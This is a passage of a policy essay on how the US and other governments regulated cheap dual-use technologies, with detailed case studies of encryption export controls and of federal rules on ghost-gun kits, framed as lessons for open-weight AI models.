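# How governments regulated dangerous technologies after they became cheap and widely available, and what carries over to AI

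## What can a government control once a dangerous technology is cheap?

A great many people can now buy, copy or build strong encryption, guns, drones, DNA synthesizers and hacking tools, which only a few states, firms or laboratories once made. All are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Governments have tried to prevent the harmful uses by licensing makers, restricting designs, monitoring ingredients and machines, registering owners and punishing misuse. That record is relevant to artificial intelligence because some developers publish the trained parameters of their models (open weights), which anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter.

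Rules written for a handful of licensed makers become hard to enforce when thousands of people can make or copy the technology, because inspectors can visit a dozen factories and read their sales ledgers but can't inspect every garage. Bajema (2018), in *WMD in the Digital Age*, a US National Defense University paper on weapons of mass destruction, attributes this wider access partly to digital files, which cost a lot to produce once and almost nothing to copy. Equipment has also become cheaper. She put the price of a gene-editing kit at under $200 and that of a basic home biology lab at between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

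A 3D printer also makes its buyer a small manufacturer. *Guns, Limbs, and Toys* (Thierer and Marcus, 2016) cites forecasts by the research firm Gartner that 56,507 3D printers priced under $10,000 would ship in 2013, and that shipments of all 3D printers would reach 496,475 in 2016. A rule for "manufacturers" then either leaves these buyers out or covers a very large number of households.

Once a dangerous technology is widely available, possessing it is also no longer useful evidence of bad intent. Bajema points out that fissile material, toxic chemicals and dangerous pathogens have few legitimate uses, so investigators had good reason to suspect an unauthorised person who held them. They have almost no reason to suspect someone merely for having a drone or a gene-editing kit. Because so many people use these things for ordinary purposes, any restriction on having them would mostly affect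 harmless people.

### Six places to put a rule

A control point is the stage at which a rule applies. There are six, and each has familiar examples outside the field of weapons:

- Maker: a company needs a licence before it may manufacture medicines.
- Design: a disposable lighter on sale in the United States must be hard for a small child to operate.
- Ingredient: an American pharmacist checks a buyer's identity before selling cold tablets that contain pseudoephedrine, from which people can make methamphetamine.
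- Machine: a tax authority requires the owner of a still to register it, while leaving sugar and yeast on open sale.
- Owner: a person who buys a car has to register it.
- Use: anyone may own a car capable of 200 km/h, and the police fine those who drive it that fast through a town.

Some control points are also chokepoints, meaning that most routes to misuse must pass through them and only a few parties run them. An ingredient that only three chemical companies supply may be a chokepoint, but one that every supermarket sells is not. Makers can also be a chokepoint while there are few of them.

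A producer control, the first of three kinds of rule discussed here, is a licence, ban or duty placed on those who make or sell the technology. It is easy to enforce when there are few firms, because firms have premises, bank accounts and something to lose. It also takes effect before anyone is hurt.

A design mandate requires manufacturers to build a product so that it identifies its user or refuses certain tasks. The legal duty still falls on the manufacturer, but the restraint stays with the product wherever it goes, so the state does not need to know who the buyers are. The mandate fails when buyers can remove the feature or build a version without it.

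A use-based rule leaves possession legal and punishes harmful acts or intent, so legitimate users give up very little. Thierer and Marcus defend something close to this as the default for 3D printing, which they call "permissionless innovation". They argue that people should generally be free to innovate without prior restraint, and that the law should deal with problems after they appear. This argument is persuasive when the damage is modest, a court can order compensation and investigators can find the person responsible. It is much weaker when one act could kill many people, because prosecuting someone afterwards can't undo the deaths.

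Use-based rules also depend on other control points more than their supporters tend to admit. Enforcing them requires connecting the act to a person, and the evidence often comes from an owner register or an identifying feature in the product. Bajema gives the example of the first US drone register. Police who saw a drone in flight could not tell who had registered it, and people planning an attack were unlikely to register at all.

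### Export control

Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. Governments used them in several of the cases below, sometimes as a substitute for domestic controls they lacked. Export controls and attempts to evade them go back at least to the eighteenth century, when Britain banned the export of textile machinery and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the ban (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*). The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress authorised the President to control exports of military equipment. In 1949 Congress made such controls a standing part of peacetime policy.

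The State Department, one of two departments that do most of the licensing, handles military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These items are on the US Munitions List, which covers services and related technical data as well as physical articles, according to *General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. Technical data includes blueprints, drawings, plans and instructions (eCFR, *§ 120.33 Technical data*), so ITAR can restrict a design even when no object crosses a border. Unless an exemption applies, an exporter needs a licence to send technical data by any means. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* extends this requirement to telephone calls and to technical data that an American describes or shows to a foreign national.

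The Commerce Department regulates exports of commercial goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its list consists mainly of dual-use items, which in export law means items with both civilian and military applications, a narrower definition than in general usage. The EAR do not cover anything that the State Department controls exclusively, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge.

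Items do move from one list to the other. Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026) describes a State Department rule, issued in September 2026, that moves some uncrewed underwater vessels to the Commerce Department. The munitions list had covered certain vessels above 3,000 pounds that can operate for long periods without human interaction. Under the rule, those of up to 8,000 pounds stay on the list only if they have navigation abilities beyond basic ones such as following waypoints and avoiding collisions, or if another entry describes them. Officials had concluded that the simpler craft no longer gave a critical military or intelligence advantage, a judgement about military value and not directly about price.

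The EAR and ITAR both exempt published information, and for cheap technologies this exemption may matter more than the control lists. Under the EAR, software or technology counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists ways to qualify, including open libraries, public conferences and websites that anyone can visit. ITAR has a parallel exemption for information in the public domain, which includes material sold at newsstands and bookstores, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. The university also warns its researchers that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence.

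Releasing a design to the public makes it hard to contain and usually also takes it outside export law. The US Export Administration Regulations make two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under control unless it meets certain conditions, one of which concerns its source code. Files for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that US law treats as the firearm itself), also stay under control when someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Both kinds of file do something when a machine runs them, and the US government has treated them more like products than publications.

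A national licence does little if the buyer can order the same item from another country. Fergusson and colleagues write that American controls in general may fail where foreign sources exist, and still cost American firms sales. Governments therefore coordinate their lists. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 member states, including Russia but not China. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, members keep a munitions list and a dual-use list, agree every change by consensus, and report certain transfers and refusals to one another. Each state decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and the WTO describes the agreed decisions as only politically binding.

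Three similar groups cover weapons of mass destruction and missiles. One of them, the Australia Group, shows that export controls can apply at several control points. It began in 1985 with ingredients, the chemicals from which a state could make chemical weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* recounts that it later expanded to machines, meaning production equipment.

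The need for consensus has become a serious constraint on updating the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto kept several additions off the lists, and that the European Union and a growing number of states then controlled those items on their own. Members could still agree on smaller changes. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records clarified entries for lasers and cameras, among others, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that members judged to have no military significance.

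The European workaround illustrates how precise a list entry has to be. In 2025 the EU added chips above a set level of peak computing power. Its 2026 update extends control to less powerful chips designed for data centres if they have enough performance per square millimetre (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026). Officials can write and enforce such a threshold because few companies make the chips. Such a list doesn't cover someone who makes an item at home from a public file and uses it in the same town.

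### The claim under test

Many writers say that regulation follows a technology downstream as it spreads. Bajema, for example, argues that emerging technologies have shifted the "intervention point", where a policy has regulatory effects, from states and manufacturers down to individuals. The following sections test the broader claim that control moves from producers to materials, uses or chokepoints.

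The claim that governments shifted from controlling producers to controlling individuals could mean only that they did so, or that they had to because producer controls had stopped working. Bajema leans towards the second reading, describing the reuse of older control mechanisms on emerging technologies as "doomed to fail". Her example of the shift is the drone register, which she also considers a weak defence against anyone who means harm. This example suggests that controlling individuals is difficult, but it does not show that controlling producers had become impossible.

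Good evidence for the claim would be a dated sequence in which a government starts with a producer control, the technology becomes cheap, and officials repeal the control or stop enforcing it and replace it with a rule on materials, uses or a chokepoint. The evidence would be stronger if the officials gave the spread of the technology as their reason. A change that followed a court ruling, or pressure from exporters losing business, would be weaker evidence because it might have happened even if the technology had stayed scarce.

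The claim that governments move away from producer controls once a technology spreads would be weaker if they kept those controls, introduced new ones, or responded with design mandates, which put the duty back on manufacturers. The same is true if some cases had no producer controls to begin with.

The claim is also vague. "Materials, uses or chokepoints" covers most of what a government could regulate other than producers, so nearly any new rule can look like confirmation. These categories also overlap with producer regulation, since an ingredient rule usually binds the companies that sell the ingredient, and a producer can itself be the chokepoint. A sensible test is who has the legal duty, and for which product. If the makers and sellers of the dangerous product still have that duty, control has not moved away from producers. The count must also leave out new controls on scarce goods.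 The EU's chip entries are recent producer controls, but hardly anybody can make an advanced chip, so they are not evidence of what happens after a technology becomes cheap.

Controls can fail completely after a government moves them to a new point, and they can stop most would-be misusers even if they stay on producers. The later comparison therefore also covers leakage, the share of would-be misusers whom a control fails to stop.

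### Why these cases, and which ones are missing

In each of these cases, a technology spread widely and governments responded with rules. Encryption and hacking tools are software, a gun file is software that a machine turns into a weapon, a benchtop DNA synthesizer is itself a machine, and a drone is a finished product that hobbyists can also assemble from parts. A pattern that appeared in all of them would be hard to attribute to a peculiarity of software or hardware. Much of the evidence is American, which is a limitation because constitutional protections for speech and gun ownership restrict options that other governments have.

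The larger problem is that the sample includes only technologies that became cheap, which leaves out nuclear weapons. According to Bajema, the means of producing materials for weapons of mass destruction have long been in the hands of a few large institutions in certain states. If licensing, secrecy and export control helped to keep a technology scarce, a study of cheap technologies would exclude it and so miss a case where producer controls succeeded. Such a sample will tend to show producer control failing even if it usually succeeds across all dangerous technologies.

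Adding nuclear weapons to the sample would not show whether early producer control works. Bajema gives treaties, export controls and sanctions much of the credit for reducing states' interest in weapons of mass destruction, but bomb material is also extremely hard to produce under any law, and one case cannot separate the two effects. The technologies that did become cheap can still support a conclusion about which controls hold better once many people can make them. They cannot show that early producer control is futile, or how often it keeps a technology from becoming cheap.

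## Why did the United States give up restricting strong encryption?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is strong when an attacker's best option is to try keys one by one and there are far too many to try. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption by requiring licences, but it never banned its residents from using it within the country. In January 2000 it dropped most of the export restriction, which had applied to the companies that made and sold encryption. A court ruling, a lobbying campaign and the failure of a rival policy all came in the same few years, so the change is weaker evidence than it first appears that governments abandon controls on producers once a technology becomes cheap.

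### PGP and the munitions list

For most of the Cold War the main users of serious cryptography were armies, diplomats and spies, and the State Department licensed its export as it licensed weapons. Exporters of items on the US Munitions List, which included strong cryptography, could generally get only individual licences, which required government approval before each transaction, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). This was workable for a firm selling forty cipher machines a year, but not for a software company with a million customers.

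Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption for email and files. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Arthur reported in the *Independent* that the maximum sentence was 51 months in prison.

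The prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann on 11 January 1996 and never said why. In their letter, which his lawyer published (Dubois, 1996), they said only that they would not prosecute him over the Usenet posting. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, told reporters that neither the law nor encryption policy had changed, according to press excerpts in a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list (*Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, 1996). One likely reason is that the evidence was weak. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996), and Dubois told The Irish Times that his client "gave it to friends" (*Zimmermann case dropped*). The government also had good reason to avoid a trial that might have produced a ruling that publishing software is protected speech.

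The export rules also treated printed source code (the human-readable text of a program) differently from the same code on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence for a floppy disk containing the code printed in the book. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the working program.

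### What a 40-bit key was worth

The government made an exception for weak products. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export the ciphers RC2 and RC4 if their keys were only 40 bits long. American firms therefore often sold two versions of the same program. Netscape's web browser came with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the search:

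- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion keys.
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion keys, which is 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many. This was the key length of DES, the US government's standard cipher since 1977.
- 128 bits: 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many as 40 bits.

A computer that can try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys.

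Between 1995 and 1998 several people broke keys in public to show how little protection these lengths gave.

| Date | Key length | Who | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist | About 120 workstations and a few larger machines | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
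| June 1997 | 56 bits | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Tens of thousands of computers across the internet | About 3 months |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group | One purpose-built machine, under $250,000 | 56 hours |

At Goldberg's speed, cracking a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years. The volunteers cracked one five months later by recruiting far more computers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did so by designing a chip solely for the task. Its machine tried roughly 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. In a January 1996 paper on minimum key lengths, seven cryptographers, including Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, had already estimated that a hobbyist with a $400 programmable chip could recover a 40-bit key in five hours, at about eight cents a key. They recommended at least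 75 bits, and 90 for data that had to stay secret for twenty years.

For intelligence agencies, the purpose of the limit was to keep keys breakable. But the limit stayed at 40 bits while computers kept getting cheaper, and eventually a student could break in an afternoon a key that only a government could break before. A cap on key length can keep criminals out while letting in the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, but only for a few years at most.

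### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a way round this problem. Americans would get strong encryption, and the government would keep a copy of the keys, an arrangement called key escrow. The NSA designed a chip for telephones, Clipper, around a secret cipher with 80-bit keys. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip left the factory with a serial number and a permanent key of its own. The government split that key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury.
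2. At the start of a call the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call.
3. The sending chip then transmitted an extra block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the temporary key, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key, together with the serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
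5. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number with a key common to all the chips, collect both parts of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen.

Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the fourth step and published it in 1994 as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a block of random data passes the test about once in that many attempts. Blaze's equipment could test one block every 38 milliseconds, so finding a fake that the other chip would accept but that was useless to the police took about 42 minutes on average. A user could then have the NSA's strong cipher without the escrow, though the wait was more practical for sending a file than for making a phone call.

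A longer checksum would have fixed this, so Blaze's result is stronger evidence against Clipper's design than against escrow in general. The bigger weakness was that Clipper was voluntary. Anyone with something to hide could buy a different telephone or encrypt the message with PGP first, and foreign customers had little reason to want a product whose keys were held by the U.S. government. Apart from government agencies, few customers bought Clipper phones. To catch people who preferred other products, the government would have had to ban those products at home, which it never did.

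### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licence rule was a prior restraint, meaning that people had to get permission before publishing. It found the rule unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for appeals and allowed no meaningful review by a court.

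The ruling was narrow. The judges did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version that a computer runs, and they said they were not treating all software as expression. *Bernstein* also left no binding precedent. The full court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case, then sent the case back to the lower court after the government changed its rules.

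Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate code because of what it does when a computer runs it, provided the government has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court didn't decide whether the export rules passed this test. Litigants have since used both parts of this reasoning in disputes over computer files for making guns.

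### The rules of 1996 and 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, and the new rules came out on 30 December. The transfer changed less in practice than the new legal category suggests. Companies could now export 56-bit products, but only for two years and only if they committed to adding key recovery, a version of escrow in which private companies could hold the keys. The order also stated that encryption software needed control because of what it does, regardless of its value as information. The administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, a few months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

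The United States substantially loosened its export controls on encryption on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to almost any customer abroad. Anyone could publish source code online without a review, provided they told the government where it was. Exporters still needed licences for some sales to foreign governments and for exports to seven countries that were embargoed or listed as sponsors of terrorism, including Iran and North Korea.

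Parts of this system survive. The Commerce Department's list still covers encryption products with secret keys longer than 56 bits. Nearly all encryption products now meet that description, but most are exported under standing exceptions. Exporters of some products must ask for a classification first or file yearly reports, and embargoes still apply. In 2021 the department stopped requiring notice of published source code unless the cryptography is non-standard.

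### Why the government gave way

Foreign availability is the explanation closest to the claim under test. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. But strong foreign products had existed for years by then, and the government had kept its controls. Clinton's 1996 order stated that American exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available. Officials did not think that PGP had made the controls pointless, and they had a reasonable argument. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and abroad in the late 1990s that often meant a browser limited to 40-bit encryption. The controls did little to stop people who looked for something better, but they kept a great deal of ordinary traffic readable.

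Commercial pressure fits the timing better. In 1991 few companies needed strong encryption for a mass market. By 1999 banks and shops were moving online, American software firms were losing sales to foreign rivals, and more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. A panel of 20 academics, lawyers and computer entrepreneurs had already called for looser export controls in 1996. The panel, which the National Research Council convened at Congress's request, found that arms-control law was "not adequate" for the security needs of an information society (Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* describes the report).

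Litigation explains a smaller part of the change. The White House announced the liberalisation in September 1999, four months after it lost *Bernstein*, and the decision to allow free publication of source code looks like a response to that ruling. But the ruling did not require the government to let Microsoft or Netscape sell finished products abroad, which was the larger concession. The failure of escrow also mattered, because it left officials with no compromise to offer. While they hoped to make key recovery standard, they could offer export licences in exchange for it, but industry refused.

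The spread of encryption made the controls less useful, but the growth of online business, which made them expensive, seems to have influenced the government more. Encryption is therefore weaker support for the claim than it first appears, because pressure from exporters was one of the alternative causes the evidence needed to rule out.

### What the weak ciphers cost later

Web servers in the 1990s supported export-grade ciphers so that foreign browsers could connect to them, and many operators never switched them off. The export rules had also limited RSA public keys, which a browser and a website use to agree on a secret key, to 512 bits. (Public keys have a mathematical structure that attackers can exploit, so they have to be much longer than secret ones.)

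In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key with about $100 of rented computing and read or change the traffic. When the researchers scanned websites that browsers trusted, over a third still accepted export-grade connections.

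In May 2015, another group announced Logjam, an attack that forced a similar downgrade on Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a key. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of these used the same 512-bit prime number, so after a single week of calculation on that number, attackers could break each connection in about a minute. American sites and users were exposed too, fifteen years after the United States dropped the rule that had called for the weak ciphers.

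### From exporters to service providers

Governments that wanted access to encrypted data turned increasingly to the companies that run messaging and storage services. In 1994, while strong encryption was still classified as a munition, Congress had already required telephone companies to build in a wiretapping capability, but did not make them decrypt messages they had no key to. Other governments have gone further. India can order large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message, and Chinese law requires telecom and internet companies to help with decryption, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

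The best-documented recent demand for access to encrypted data came from Britain. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, can serve a company with a technical capability notice, a secret order that in effect requires the company to design its products so that it keeps the ability to hand over data. Apple received one in January 2025. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud storage on the customer's own devices, so that Apple can't read the contents even with a court order. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025.

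Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports a tribunal document under which the notice applied to iCloud users everywhere, although the tribunal was working from "assumed facts", which allow a secret case to be argued in public. The American government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Within weeks Britain issued a new notice covering only British users, and that October the tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Apple said it still could not offer the feature in Britain.

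Apple brought a second claim in July 2026, according to the tribunal's judgment of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The government had argued that even admitting that it had issued a notice would damage national security. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges rejected this argument and confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The judges did not rule on whether the notice is lawful, and a full hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

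The European Union has tried another way to reach message content. In 2022 the European Commission proposed orders that would make providers scan for child sexual abuse material, including on encrypted services (Mondaq's *Chat Control*). With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys, so providers would have to scan messages on the device before they are encrypted, which is called client-side scanning. The Parliament rejected scanning on encrypted services in 2023. The member states could not agree on the proposal, and in October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed dropping mandatory scanning.

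That left voluntary scanning. Its temporary legal basis expired in April 2026, and a replacement now runs until April 2028. The version of the replacement that the Parliament adopted in July excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026). The permanent law was still open in early December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out, but a leaked proposal from Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations, would have removed their explicit protection from the voluntary scheme. German lawyers warned in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that this could allow client-side scanning to return. The next negotiating session was due on 8 December.

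### The police case and the cryptographers' reply

Police argue that encryption should not put evidence beyond the reach of a judge. A British government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that online data should be no different. The European Commission says that 85 percent of criminal investigations now depend on electronic evidence (Observador's *Comissão Europeia propõe roteiro para acesso de dados digitais de criminalidade*, 2025). It also says that reports of online grooming rose twelvefold in three years (CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*).

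These figures show how much police rely on digital evidence, but not how often encryption defeats an investigation, which is what matters here. Official attempts to measure this have gone badly. The FBI claimed that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once.

Cryptographers reply that anyone who finds or steals a way in built for the police can use it too. This happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when intruders took over the lawful wiretapping function in Vodafone's network and used it to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. FREAK and Logjam exposed a related problem, since a deliberate weakness had stayed in the system long after the government stopped requiring it.

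Scanning also makes errors. More than 600 scientists wrote to EU negotiators in December 2026 that nobody can yet detect new abuse images or grooming with error rates "below a few percent" (TechRadar's *Chat Control*). Even a 1 percent error rate would flag ten million innocent messages a day on a service that carries a billion. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, answers that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy, and that searching only the accounts of named suspects would be a mistake given the scale of abuse. The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, since matching an image against a list is much easier than recognising a new one.

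They also disagree about whether criminals would switch to other tools. Clipper's critics assumed that they would, and a determined criminal can still encrypt files before uploading them. Martin recounts that officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about an access scheme. The 40-bit browsers suggest that GCHQ is right about people who never think about encryption. PGP is a better guide to the organised groups that do think about it, which the government usually mentions first.

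Police can sometimes get into an encrypted phone without a law requiring manufacturers to build access into every phone. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and dropped the case when an outside contractor opened the phone. The Dutch justice minister has said that EU plans for "decryption" concern seized phones like this one, not chat messages (Security.NL's *Minister*). Opening phones one at a time is slow and expensive, and it relies on flaws the manufacturer has not yet fixed, which criminals can also use.

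## Can a serial number on one part control home-built guns?

American federal law controls guns mainly through the businesses that make, import and sell them, and it identifies each gun by a serial number on one part. This worked while almost every gun came from a factory. By the late 2010s, companies were selling kits that let a beginner build an unmarked pistol at home, and police were finding more and more ghost guns, which are working firearms without a serial number.

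The government gave up most of its control over producers of encryption, but it kept its control over gun producers and in 2022 extended it to the companies that sold ghost gun kits. The change seems to have closed off the easiest way to get an unmarked gun, though there is no good estimate of how much violence it prevented. It does not stop people from printing the regulated part themselves.

### Why the law regulates one part

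Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, soon after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. According to the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the main ruling on ghost guns, Congress had found that criminals could too easily get hard-to-trace guns, often by post. Under the Act, businesses that make, import or deal in firearms need a federal licence and must keep sales records. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on each gun. In 1993, Congress also required dealers to run background checks on private buyers.

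All these duties apply only to a "firearm". Two parts of the Act's definition matter here:

- Subsection (A) covers a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, that is designed to do so, or that someone may "readily" convert to do so.
- Subsection (B) covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon.

A bare frame therefore counts as a gun even when a shop sells it alone, so the buyer needs a background check. A barrel does not count as a gun, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, accepts that subsection (A) gives it no power over "standalone triggers, barrels, stocks, or magazines".

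A 1938 law covered "any part or parts" of a gun. The Senate's report on the 1968 bill called it impractical to control every small part, and the frame was a sensible one to keep. Every gun needs a frame, the other parts attach to it, and owners rarely replace it, so one serial number can identify a gun for decades. Few people could make a frame in 1968. ATF later wrote that the equipment, materials and designs were then "far too expensive" for individuals to make guns practically or reliably. Every gun still needs a frame, but it is no longer true that few people can make one.

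The Act does not require people to mark guns they make for their own use, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains. They need a licence only if they make guns as a business. In 1968 this exemption covered a small number of skilled hobbyists.

### How police trace a gun

The United States has no central register of gun owners, and since 1986 federal law has forbidden the government to create one. Police who recover a gun have to reconstruct its sales history from private business records:

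1. The police send the gun's make, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia.
2. Staff there ask the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler or dealer received that gun.
3. They follow the sales records from one business to the next until they reach a shop that sold it to the public.
4. The shop finds the form that the buyer filled in for the background check and gives ATF the name. If the shop has closed, staff search the records that it had to hand over.
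5. The police interview the buyer, who may have sold the gun since. Federal law usually requires no record of a private sale between residents of the same state.

A trace of an unmarked gun fails at the first step, because the manufacturer has no serial number to look up. Police sent ATF about 45,000 suspected home-made guns between 2016 and 2021, and ATF traced fewer than 1 percent of them to a buyer. The government told the Supreme Court that attempts to trace these guns were "almost entirely futile".

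According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics reply that serial numbers matter less to investigations than ATF claims, and that more marking would be a needless burden. They have a point about single cases, because a successful trace gives police the name of the first buyer, who is often not the person who fired the gun, and a criminal can file the number off. Traces are more useful in bulk, when dozens of crime guns lead back to the same shop or buyer. The benefit of the background check doesn't depend on tracing, because the check happens before the buyer has the gun.

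Tracing also depends on old paperwork. In *A Good First Step Toward Restoring the ORIGINAL 2nd Amendment*, a report for a pro-gun outlet, Crump writes that ATF plans to destroy the records of dealers that have closed after a fixed period. If that period is short, many older guns with intact serial numbers will become untraceable too.

### How kits stayed outside the definition

The law covers a finished receiver but not a block of aluminium, so ATF had to decide at which point in the machining the law begins to apply. For decades, companies sent in samples of individual products, and ATF examined how complete each one was and replied with a letter. Companies learned to stop machining just before that point and sold receivers that lacked a few holes or cavities as "80 percent" receivers, though the percentage has no legal meaning.

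A Nevada company, Polymer80, sold the best-known kit under the name "Buy Build Shoot". It contained every component of a Glock-type pistol, but the buyer had to remove some small tabs from the plastic frame and drill a few holes. The sellers held that the box contained no firearm, because the unfinished frame was not yet a frame and the other parts had never been regulated, so they could post it to anybody without a licence, a background check, a sales record or a serial number. When ATF tested the kit, a person who had never seen one built a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

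Some hobbyists bought these kits because they enjoyed building guns. But people with felony convictions, who could not pass a background check at a gun shop, could order the same kits.

### The 2022 rule

ATF issued a rule in April 2022 that changed its reading of "firearm" so that the existing duties applied to more companies. The rule took effect that August and did not ban kits or home-made guns.

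A parts kit now counts as a firearm if its maker designed it to fire a projectile or if a buyer can "readily" complete, assemble or convert it to do so. The same test applies to an unfinished frame or receiver. "Readily" means fairly efficiently, quickly and easily, which ATF judges by eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of other parts, expense, scope and feasibility. The rule exempts raw material, such as an unmachined casting or a plain block of metal, until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

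ATF also began to consider the frame together with whatever is supplied with it. A company that wants a ruling on a product must submit any templates, tools, instructions and marketing material that come with it. These matter because a frame that takes a machinist an afternoon to finish may take a beginner half an hour with the right template. Earlier letters that had cleared unfinished frames were no longer valid.

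Federal law still doesn't require people who build guns at home to mark them. But a licensed dealer who takes one of these guns into stock must put a serial number on it within seven days or before transferring it, whichever comes first. The rule also requires dealers to keep their sales records indefinitely, instead of for 20 years.

The legal duty stayed with the companies that sell the dangerous product, rather than moving to materials, uses or owners, and it now covers more of those companies. ATF justified the change by pointing to cheaper technology, so in this case a government responded to the spread of a technology by regulating more producers.

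### Bondi v. VanDerStok

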